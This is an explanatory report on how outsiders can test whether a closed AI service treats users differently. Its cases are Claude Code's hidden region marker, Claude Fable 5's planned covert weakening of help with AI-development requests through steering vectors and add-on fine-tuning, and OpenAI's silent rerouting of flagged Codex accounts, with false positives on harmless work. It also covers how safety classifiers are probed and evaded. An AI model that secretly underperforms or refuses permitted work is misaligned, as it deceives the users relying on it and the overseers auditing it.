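# Verifying from outside that a closed AI model has no hidden user-conditional behavior

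## What user-conditional behavior is and why its absence is hard to show

An AI system has user-conditional behavior if its response to the same request depends on who the user is, where they are or which account they use. Suppose two programmers who pay for the same AI model each ask it for a Python function that looks up a customer by name in a database. One gets code that handles the name safely, while the other gets code that pastes the name directly into the database command, so that anyone who types a specially written "name" can read or delete the whole table (an attack called SQL injection). Both functions work when the programmers try them. If the second programmer got the weaker version because of the country on her account, the service has user-conditional behavior. She has no easy way to find out, because she sees only her own answers.

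The absence of user-conditional behavior is hard to show in a closed model because outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. The provider keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the instructions and the serving software on its own machines. Customers reach the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests.

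### The definition, and the trouble with randomness

Write P(y | x, u) for the probability that the system returns answer y when user u sends request x. A system has no user-conditional behavior if, for every request x, every answer y and all users u and v,

P(y | x, u) = P(y | x, v).

Here u stands for everything about the sender that is not in the request, such as the account, location, payment card and history. Both sides have to refer to the same moment. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured hosted models with publicly available weights, found that a model offered under the same name can behave differently depending on where and when a customer calls it. If a tester compares one user's results from Monday with another user's results from Friday, a difference could come from either the user or the time.

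The formula compares probabilities because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even when the user stays the same. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software usually draws each token at random from a list of likely ones, so repeated runs can differ a lot. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 build the same web application seven times under identical settings. The hand-written styling code ranged from 41 to 626 lines, and scores on a 42-point functional test ranged from 38 to 42.

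The security of generated code varies too. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models 26 coding prompts covering nine common kinds of weakness and ran two automated scanners over the results. First drafts were clean 54 percent of the time for Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and 31 percent for Haiku 4.5, the worst. Those are averages, and some prompts will give steadier results than others. But if a prompt yields clean code half the time, two customers whom the provider treats exactly alike will get one clean function and one flawed one in half of cases, so they can't infer anything about the provider from one such difference.

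Testers used to be able to reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering the "temperature", a setting that many APIs offer. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. But according to Mehta, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any setting except the default, and so do OpenAI's reasoning models. Answers can also vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at that setting about the physicist Richard Feynman.

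The cause is ordinary rounding error. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the last digits of the result, and that order depends on how many other customers' requests the server is processing in the same batch. Occasionally a changed digit makes the model choose a different token when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then differs. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers matched.

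If answers depend slightly on server load, and different regions use different data centers, the exact equality in the definition will fail by a small margin even in an honest service. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) sent one unchanging prompt from one account to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the label that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the server configuration. Across 69,600 responses, it found between 37 and 223 different labels per model name, including for dated versions that researchers treat as frozen. A new label need not mean noticeably different answers. Still, if one account encounters that many configurations, two accounts will seldom match exactly, so an auditor has to decide how much difference is too much.

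### Where a condition can enter

The programmer's request starts in the client software, which is the app, web page or command-line tool on her computer. That program can read her time zone and language and attach them to what she typed. Outsiders can see more of this layer than of any other because they can take the program apart and record what it sends. The hidden region marker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was in this layer.

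Once the request reaches the provider, server software checks the account and the IP address, which roughly indicates the user's location. A router then selects the model or settings. Outsiders can see only what the provider chooses to reveal about this process, typically a model name and a token count. Even this information is weak evidence, and *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out that a malicious operator could easily rewrite the counts.

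A router could weaken the code a user gets without swapping the model. Claude Opus 4.7 has a "reasoning effort" setting, which governs how much it works through a problem before answering. When Mehta raised it one step, the number of applications that worked fully on the first try rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. A provider that secretly lowered the setting for some accounts would be giving them worse software under the same model name. The hidden downgrade in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also happened on the server, so inspecting the client could not have caught it.

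Next the server adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message and usually hidden from the user. It can include facts about the user's account. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print what it held about him, including his country, the name on his account, the account's age in weeks, his phone model and his subscription plan. This evidence comes from the model's own output, which may contain errors or gaps, but an outsider can rarely get better evidence of what the system prompt contains.

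A small amount of hidden text can change the code a model writes. Mehta found that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, adds its own system prompt, which includes instructions to make interfaces look polished. He condensed those instructions into one paragraph and tested Opus 4.7 with and without it at the higher effort setting. All 6 applications worked on the first try without the paragraph, but only 1 of 6 did with it, even though the paragraph didn't mention cutting corners. The samples are small, and he ran the two batches weeks apart.

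The model's input also includes stored memory of earlier chats. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) found that the same question can get markedly different answers in different users' sessions. ChatGPT lists some of the remembered material under an answer as "Sources", but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says this list may leave out some of the factors that shaped the response.

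All of this text then reaches the weights. Training can leave a trigger in them, an input or circumstance that switches on a hidden behavior, and a customer with black-box access cannot look for it directly. The weights act only on their input, so a country in a billing database cannot set off a trigger unless an earlier layer writes it into the text or the router picks a differently trained model based on it. Willison's printout suggests that ChatGPT's servers were already writing such facts into the text for ordinary personalization.

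Output filters run last. These programs check the finished answer and may block or replace it before the customer sees it. If she gets a refusal, she usually can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

An outsider who only reads answers is therefore testing every layer at once. This helps with detection, because a condition in any layer matters only if it affects some answer, but it makes it hard to tell which layer is responsible.

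### Disclosed and hidden conditions

Plenty of user-conditional behavior is public. Providers restrict some content by age, follow each country's laws, sell better models to people who pay more, and offer sensitive tools, such as those for security testing, only to vetted customers. OpenAI states that memory features vary by plan, region, platform and workspace, and that parents can manage them on linked teen accounts. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the help page for a year-in-review feature, excludes business and education accounts and unsupported countries, and says the feature may still be rolling out to some accounts. Each of these differences breaks the equation, but can be discovered without an audit.

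A hidden condition is one the provider has not told users about, but some conditions are only partly disclosed. According to ChatGPT's memory page, ChatGPT may still draw on some context for safety and security reasons after a user switches memory off, but only in unusual, high-stakes cases. Readers learn that a condition exists, but not what triggers it or how it changes the answers, so it would be hard to tell whether the disclosure covers a particular difference.

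Secrecy doesn't prove bad intent either. Ristea and Mavroudis count staged rollouts, account-specific policies and A/B tests among the routine reasons one model name leads to different systems. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns one of two versions and compares the results. The equation fails for as long as the test runs if each account keeps the same version, but it holds if the software picks again at random for every request, because each user then has the same odds of getting either version.

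Disclosed differences also make hidden ones harder to find. Suppose a provider openly adapts its answers to one country's law. A tester who compares accounts there with accounts elsewhere will find differences, and then has to work out whether the law explains all of them. Comparing only accounts within the same country would avoid this problem, but it would also miss any hidden behavior that depends on country.

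### Cues in the text and cues in the account

An identity cue is any sign of who the user is. Some cues are in the text, such as a name or the sentence "I work for a hospital in Brazil". Others are metadata, meaning the account record, IP address or payment details. A cue in the text changes the request x, so the definition needs to separate the request into a task and a cue, so that answers to the same task can be compared under different cues. Testers make this comparison with matched-pair probes, which are two requests that are identical except for one identity cue.

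Text cues are easy to test because one person with one account can send thousands of matched pairs in an afternoon. Testing metadata cues takes real accounts, local network connections and payment cards that pass the provider's checks, and the work grows with each country added. Finding no response to text cues also doesn't rule out a response to metadata cues. For example, a typed mention of Brazil might have no effect on the model, while a router in front of it treats requests from Brazilian IP addresses differently.

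### Why a clean result proves so little

To prove that user-conditional behavior exists, a tester needs only one request that gets different answers for two sets of users, with enough repeats to rule out chance. Proving that it doesn't exist would require covering every request, every user and every date. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in a neighboring problem, providers who secretly swap in a cheaper model. It defines a provider as honest if the distributions of answers match for all prompts, and dishonest if they differ for some prompt. Sampling can therefore show that a provider is dishonest, but not that it is honest. A modest grid of 100 coding requests, 50 countries and 4 subscription plans, with 20 repeats of each combination, takes 400,000 calls and covers only those 100 requests in one short period.

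Random sampling can show that a hidden difference is rare, but not that it is absent. If a tester draws n combinations of user and request at random and finds no difference, they can say with 95 percent confidence that any hidden difference affects fewer than about 3/n of all combinations. For 3,000 comparisons, that limit is about one in a thousand. A condition aimed at the staff of a single newspaper would affect far fewer combinations than that, even though it would affect every person it targeted.

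The bound also assumes that each comparison would detect a difference if there were one, but often it would not. In the example of the two programmers, suppose the provider has cut the share of clean code from 50 percent to 40 percent for one country. A tester who compares 100 answers from that country with 100 from another, using an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level, will miss the cut about 70 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of catching it, the tester needs roughly 385 answers from each country.

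Published tests differ widely in how well they detect a substitute model that answers only some queries. Cai and colleagues found that a method that compares samples of text did no better than chance when a compressed version of a model supplied a fifth of the answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test built on questions at the edge of a model's factual knowledge. In simulations, it detected a substitute 95 percent of the time when the substitute handled only 15 percent of traffic, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents once the team had a reference to compare against. The two teams were looking for different substitutes, so their results aren't directly comparable. The newer test would also do little for the programmer with the flawed function, because it identifies which model is answering, and the right model with an added instruction to write careless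 code would presumably still recall the same facts.

A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that the service treats people alike, or that the test was too small or measured the wrong thing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and found that none had stated beforehand how small a difference would count as no difference.

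### Equivalence within a margin

Statisticians have a tool for this, the equivalence test. The auditor first declares a margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Then, in place of the usual starting assumption that there is no difference, the auditor assumes that the true difference D is at least as large as m, and tries to refute that from both sides:

- first hypothesis to reject: D ≤ −m
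- second hypothesis to reject: D ≥ +m

If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, the auditor concludes that D lies between −m and +m. This is equivalent to checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for D lies entirely within that range. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof. A small, low-effort audit produces a wide interval that extends beyond the margin, so the auditor can't conclude that D lies within it. Under the ordinary test, the same audit would have found no significant difference.

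The price is sample size. If both countries really get clean code half the time, an auditor needs about 1,700 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points. For two points it is about 10,700. The count grows with the square of the precision, so halving the margin costs four times as many answers. (Singh publishes tables of such counts for compressed models, but they run low: his formula gives about a 60 percent chance of success where he states 80.)

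Choosing the margin is a judgment about harm. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed ten points between the two languages. Four models showed a detectable gap of at most 4.8 points and passed as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A ten-point margin seems reasonable for puzzles, but with the same margin a provider could insert security flaws into an extra four percent of the code it writes for one country and still pass.

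An average can also hide differences that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems. Their overall scores differed by 0.58 points, but on nearly 18 percent of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. An auditor could likewise find that users in two countries get code of equal average quality, even though one country gets worse database code and better code of every other kind. The auditor therefore has to decide what to measure as well as how precisely to measure it.

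An auditor can still defend a claim that states its limits, such as that in the first week of March, 200 listed coding requests, each sent ten times from accounts in each of two countries, produced code with scanner findings at rates that differed by less than five percentage points. Ristea and Mavroudis would also require the claim to be "bound", meaning that the model's name leads to the same configuration throughout the stated context, which can be a period, a jurisdiction or a population of users. Otherwise, the result may be true of the system the auditor tested without being evidence about the one a customer uses next month. The claim also assumes that the provider treated the test accounts like any others. Cai and colleagues note that a provider that recognizes the test prompts can send only those to the proper model.

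Auditors can widen such a claim by drawing users at random, repeating the test on other dates or measuring more things. They can also make a firmer claim about only one layer of the system. For example, an auditor who reads a client program line by line can establish, without sampling or a margin of error, that this version adds no region marker for anyone who runs it, but learns nothing about the server.

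## Reading the client software: the hidden region marker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant, runs on the programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model. Each request includes background text for the model, with a line giving today's date. From version 2.1.91, released on April 2, 2026, until about the start of July, the program altered the punctuation of that line for some users, depending on their computer's timezone and the internet address they had set it to send requests to.

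### How the marker worked

By default, Claude Code sends its requests to api.anthropic.com. Users can choose another address through a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. Some companies use it to pass all requests through their own gateway, and resellers use it to sell access to Claude through theirs. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published a readable version of the code. It works like this:

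1. If the setting is empty or points to api.anthropic.com, the program writes the ordinary date line and checks nothing else.
2. Otherwise, it compares the host name (such as proxyai.com) with a list of domains. A host matches if it is a listed domain or a subdomain of one.
3. It searches the host name for 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", which point to Chinese AI companies.
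4. It checks whether the computer's timezone is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, both in mainland China.
5. It picks one of four similar-looking apostrophes for the word "Today's" to record the domain and keyword matches. If the timezone is Chinese, it also replaces the hyphens in the date with slashes.

With four possible apostrophes and two possible separators, there are eight possible lines. The codes in the table are the characters' numbers in Unicode, the standard catalog of text characters.

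| Host name matches | Any other timezone | Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi |
|---|---|---|
| Neither list (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| A listed domain (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| A keyword (U+02BC) | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
| Both (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

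The line at the top left is identical to the one that users of the default address get, which leaves seven distinct marks.

Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries in the domain list. They include large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and sites that appear to resell or relay access to Claude. The first entry is just "cn", so any host name ending in .cn matched, such as that of a Chinese university's own gateway.

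The marker was a poor guide to a user's location. Schmalbach found that the code never looked up the user's IP address or checked for a VPN. A programmer in Shanghai who used the default address got the ordinary line, while one in Berlin who went through a listed reseller got a marked line.

Anthropic also scrambled both lists, so a search of the program for "deepseek" would not have found them. The scrambling was weak. It combined each byte with a fixed number, 91, and the program contained everything needed to undo it.

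### How outsiders found and confirmed it

According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the marker first. Thereallo, a web developer, published the code on June 30 after inspecting an installed copy of version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons. Anthropic distributes the program in a compressed form with meaningless function names, but a patient reader can still follow the logic.

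Thereallo's computer used the default address, so it would have sent the ordinary line every time. Thereallo found the condition anyway by reading the code. Someone testing from outside would have had to guess that the program treated custom addresses differently, and then try one on the list.

Thereallo also gave the file's hash, a short value computed from its contents that would almost certainly be different if even one byte of the file changed. Anyone whose copy has the same hash has the same program, so a finding on one computer applies to everyone who installed that file.

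Schmalbach dated the change by comparing neighboring versions. In 2.1.90, the program inserted the date directly into the line. In 2.1.91, it passed the date through a new function that contained the checks. An auditor who has already examined one version only needs to examine what changed in the next.

Some developers already do this with prompts. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) describes a tool that collects Claude Code's system prompts and tool descriptions and shows how they differ between versions. But on a computer with ordinary settings, the date line looked the same before and after the marker was added, so comparing prompts recorded there would have missed it.

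The security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed the finding in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*. The Chinese security company Antiy also took samples apart and reports the same timezone, address and keyword checks in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*.

### Anthropic's explanation and the removal

*Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reported that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, confirmed the finding on X. Shihipar called the marker an experiment, launched in March, to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). He said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker.

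The motive is plausible because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China and, according to Agentpedia, in February it accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The March date fits less well with Schmalbach's comparison, in which the code first appears in the April 2 release, though Shihipar may have meant when the project started.

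Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had reason to look for resellers but argued that it could have used a documented data field instead. A determined reseller could also defeat the marker by changing the host name and timezone. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks".

It's unclear which release removed the marker. Agentpedia says it was 2.1.197, but Anthropic's release note *v2.1.197*, dated June 30, lists only a new model. The Next Web (2026) reports that the team merged the removal on July 1, which would point to a later release. But the long list of changes in Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, dated July 1, doesn't include the removal either. The notes for 2.1.91 also omit the marker's introduction, so an auditor would have to compare the programs themselves to date either change.

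### Did the server treat marked users differently?

The published code, the independent checks and Shihipar's confirmation leave no serious doubt that Claude Code marked some users' requests, but they don't show that those users got different answers.

A marked request went first to the custom address, whose operator alone decided what to pass on to Anthropic. Schmalbach, who ran the marking logic but captured no live traffic, therefore did not claim that every marked request reached Anthropic. If one did, Anthropic could have recorded the mark, suspended the account or changed the answer. The stated purpose makes sense only if Anthropic read at least some of the marks, but Anthropic could have used them to catch resellers without changing any answers.

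Antiy rates the evidence for the client code as moderate to high, but treats any blocking, downgrading or rerouting on the server as an inference. It is cautious on this point even though the rest of its report is fiercely critical of Anthropic. According to the security company Penligent, Anthropic has published no technical account of how its servers processed the marks or how long it kept them.

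The marker could also have affected answers without any server software checking for it. The date line was part of the model's input, and even a changed apostrophe can slightly alter next-token probabilities. The effect was probably tiny, but a tester could have measured it with matched-pair probes, sending the same coding requests from one account under each of the eight date lines and comparing the results. Such a test would have missed a server rule that required both the mark and something else, such as a suspicious payment record, and it can't be run retrospectively.

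### What the March source leak showed

Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's original source code two days before the release that introduced the marker. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update had included a file meant for internal debugging. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leaked version was 2.1.88. The marker first appeared in 2.1.91, so reading the leaked code could not have revealed it. Claude Code gets a new version every few days, and an inspection covers only one version.

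The leak did reveal code that the public program doesn't contain. Kim, a developer who read the source on the day it came out, found sections that run only when the user type is "ant", meaning an Anthropic employee. He also described an "undercover mode", which tells the model to leave out internal code names and the phrase "Claude Code" when it works on projects outside the company. Anthropic's build process strips this mode from the public version, as finisky also explains in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*. Reading the public program can therefore establish what it does for the public, but not what a different build does for employees.

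Kim also found feature flags, which are switches in the program that Anthropic's server controls. One flag helped control a defense against distillation. When it was on, Claude Code sent a request for the server to add descriptions of fake tools to the system prompt, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model would collect false data. The defense also depended on a setting fixed when Anthropic built the program, and it ran only when Claude Code was used from the command line and connected directly to Anthropic. A reader can see all of these conditions in the source code, but can't see how the server has set the flag for other people.

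Such flags can make identical copies of a program behave differently for different users. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Anthropic could switch on one of the leaked features for individual accounts. ppb1701 writes in *Do Not Blow Your Cover* that the program can receive new settings and flags every hour without the user doing anything. Inspecting the code can therefore show what the program might do, but not which users will get which behavior, because the server controls that.

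On November 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added an option that stops Claude Code from fetching flags from the server, so every flag keeps the default value built into the program. Auditors can use this option to make the client's behavior easier to reproduce, but their results apply only to people who also use it, because anyone with ordinary settings still gets whatever flags the server sends.

Code that shows a program collecting information about a user may not show what the company does with that information. The leaked source included a search for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks". Kim told Scientific American that the search measures user frustration and doesn't change the model's responses, but the client code alone can't confirm that the responses stay the same.

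### Capturing what the program sends

An auditor can also record the program's traffic, usually by passing it through a recording program on their own computer. The recording program can decrypt the requests because the auditor controls the machine. In July 2026, a researcher called cereblab captured traffic from Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, for *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*. cereblab set up a throwaway project containing fake passwords and keys that would be easy to recognize in the traffic.

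They did turn up, because the tool was uploading whole projects along with their full edit history. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a test on a 12 GB project, the tool sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to xAI's cloud storage, though the model never read the project's files. From one intercepted upload, cereblab recovered a file that the agent had been instructed not to open. Unlike the analysis of the Claude Code marker, this was direct evidence of what left the computer.

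Traffic capture can also reveal things that are hard to find in the code. Kim describes a field in Claude Code's requests that the main program fills with five zeros. Just before the request is sent, a lower layer of software replaces the zeros with a computed value that helps the server recognize a genuine copy of Claude Code. Someone who read only the main program would not see that value.

A recording of Claude Code's requests shows only what happened under the conditions of the test. On the default address, it would have shown the ordinary date line every time. Auditors learn more by reading the code to find the conditions and then recreating them while recording. To test for the marker, they could have pointed a listed host name to their own computer, set the timezone to Shanghai and checked the bytes of the apostrophe. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,”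 says Anthropic* (2026) recommends capturing full requests to look for odd characters, and keeping a record of program versions and hashes.

Grok Build also shows how quickly a captured result can go out of date. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that xAI stopped the uploads after the discovery by changing a flag on its server. The upload code stayed in the program, even in later updates. A user who tested the same copy before and after the change would have got opposite results. While the code remained, xAI could presumably have turned the uploads back on.

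xAI then published the tool's source code. Willison (2026) found remnants of the upload system, including a function that now only returned an error. The code came as a single release with no earlier versions, so nobody could use it to trace how the uploads had developed. Published source also reassures users only if the company built the program they installed from that same source, a problem that returns with published software images for servers.

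These methods work best on programs that people install. A chat website's server sends the code each time a user opens the page and can send different code to different accounts, so users may have no common file to compare. Customers who call an API directly often write their own client, so they have no provider software to inspect. In both cases, nearly everything that could depend on the user's identity happens on the provider's servers, as the hidden downgrade in Claude Fable 5 did.

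## Downgrades applied on the server: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities, risks and safeguards, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would give weaker help with certain requests without telling the user. Four months earlier, OpenAI had begun sending some users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, at first without notifying them in the program. Both companies made these changes on their own servers.

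### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that look for restricted topics, to the public version. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, the service openly switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development" differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the paragraph, which gives examples such as building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training) and designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would go on answering these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as:

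- **Prompt modification.** The server changes the text of the request, or adds to it, before the model reads it.
- **Steering vectors.** As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Engineers can find a direction in those numbers that goes with some trait, for example by comparing the activations for careful and careless answers. The server then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets how hard to push.
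- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT).** Engineers train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. In a common version, a layer uses W + BA in place of its weight matrix W, where B and A are two narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. A server can load the add-on for one request and leave it out for the next.

With any of these methods, the service could truthfully report that Fable 5 had written the answer. A test that identifies which model is responding would probably have found nothing wrong.

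Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Outsiders had no data to check these estimates against.

### The protest and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

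Lambert objected to the secrecy, while Howard's objection would apply equally to an open restriction. Anthropic gave separate reasons for the secrecy and the restriction. It restricted the requests because it feared speeding up other AI developers who might not have comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Anthropic gave its reason for the secrecy with its apology, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic explained that if users see a notice every time the classifier reacts, they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible classifier therefore has to be harder to evade, which takes time to get right, whereas Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives.

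On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

According to the revised system card, dated June 11 (Anthropic, 2026), the apps now send a flagged request to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. The API blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the switch.

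Anthropic's argument about probing is sound within its scope, and it poses a problem for auditors. Auditors map the limits of a safeguard in the same way as people who want to get around it, so a notice that helps auditors also helps those people.

### A condition on the request

As Anthropic described it, the content of the request triggered the safeguard, not the user's identity. The figure of 0.1 percent of organizations reflects how few customers do this kind of work. If two accounts had sent the same question about a pretraining pipeline, both should have got the same weakened help. The safeguard therefore satisfied P(y | x, u) = P(y | x, v) and was not user-conditional in the strict sense.

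An outsider would have faced the same detection problem, though. Affected users had no full-strength version to compare their answers with, and nothing in an answer marked it as weakened. The service would also have looked the same from outside if Anthropic had made the classifier consider the account as well as the request.

In one respect, the Fable 5 safeguard would have been harder to find than a user-conditional one. An auditor who sent identical requests from two accounts would have found no difference, because the server would have weakened both answers. The auditor would have needed another baseline, such as Opus 4.8's performance on the same tasks. If Fable 5 clearly beat Opus 4.8 on ordinary programming but not on building training infrastructure, that would have been suspicious, but Fable 5 could also have been less good at building training infrastructure than at ordinary programming.

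### How OpenAI rerouted requests and accounts

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then rates their risk. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to record strikes against each account.

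The less capable model was GPT-5.2. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's command-line coding tool, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags, until the user joined a verification program or the restriction ended.

Rerouting a whole account is user-conditional behavior in the strict sense. Suppose two programmers make the same request for help renaming a button, but one of them spent the previous week testing a login system for weaknesses. That programmer gets GPT-5.2, while the other gets GPT-5.3-Codex.

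### What Codex users learned, and when

OpenAI disclosed the general policy on the first day, but only in the system card. Its launch post, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), warned that the company's monitors might affect developers doing security work, but didn't mention that those developers might get a different model.

On February 12, a paying user noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and posted the result on Hacker News as *Ask HN* (2026). In the server's response, the model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a statement that the company planned to add notices about the rerouting to all versions of Codex.

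The notice entered the client's code on February 16. As Matin (2026) describes in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, the client compares the model the user asked for with the model the server reports, and shows one warning per turn if they differ. According to a March copy of OpenAI's documentation, *Codex*, the newest test version of the command-line tool had the notice and the other clients would follow within days.

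For at least 11 days, users could learn from the system card that rerouting existed and from their logs that it had happened to them, but the program itself displayed no notice. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 was more secretive, because affected users would have had no log entry to find.

The warning works only if the server accurately reports which model it used. If OpenAI had returned the requested model's name, the new code would have found no mismatch, and the Hacker News user would have had only an impression that the tool had changed.

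### Wrongly flagged accounts and identity verification

OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, accepting that it would also flag harmless ones. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI found that only 37.1 percent of the user prompts and 24.1 percent of the model responses flagged by the second stage belonged in the restricted categories. The error rate in everyday traffic could be quite different, because OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and examples that had fooled an earlier version.

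*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* collects complaints from February to April 2026. One user got a flag while reorganizing the interface of their own program, and another while working on a machine learning competition. In a Hacker News discussion posted by usefulposter, a user not speaking for OpenAI wrote that a bug had flagged accounts by mistake and that the company seemed to have fixed it.

Users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people doing legitimate security work. Individuals had to verify their identity on a web page, while companies could apply for a whole team. A programmer flagged by mistake might have to prove their identity to use a model they were already paying for. OpenAI acknowledged that the program might not suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. The user who posted *Ask HN*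 later reported that the rerouting had returned after they verified their identity.

### OpenAI's current rules

The arrangement no longer applies in its original form. The forum user KenkoGeek (2026) noted in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset* that by June 2 both models had been removed from the version of Codex included with ChatGPT subscriptions.

An OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6 describes a visible delay instead of an automatic downgrade. Codex shows a message while an extra safety check runs, then either continues the answer or reports that it can't show the content. The user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models "through this control". That promise covers the retry button and doesn't commit OpenAI to announcing every change on the server.

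OpenAI still applies some measures to whole accounts. If an account sends many requests that its systems classify as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on everything the account sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. Further risky activity can extend the period.

The API has separate rules. OpenAI states in *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Cyber, that it may temporarily revoke access and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If a business labels its end users with a "safety identifier", OpenAI can restrict one of them after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organization. A customer can appeal to have access restored before a seven-day period ends.

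Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and lists identity verification and hardware security keys among its account requirements. It says approved users of the Codex app can turn on reduced refusals for a request. OpenAI also published a comparison of default and trusted access on the same prompt, which asked for a working demonstration of a known software flaw. The default-access example shows a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk.

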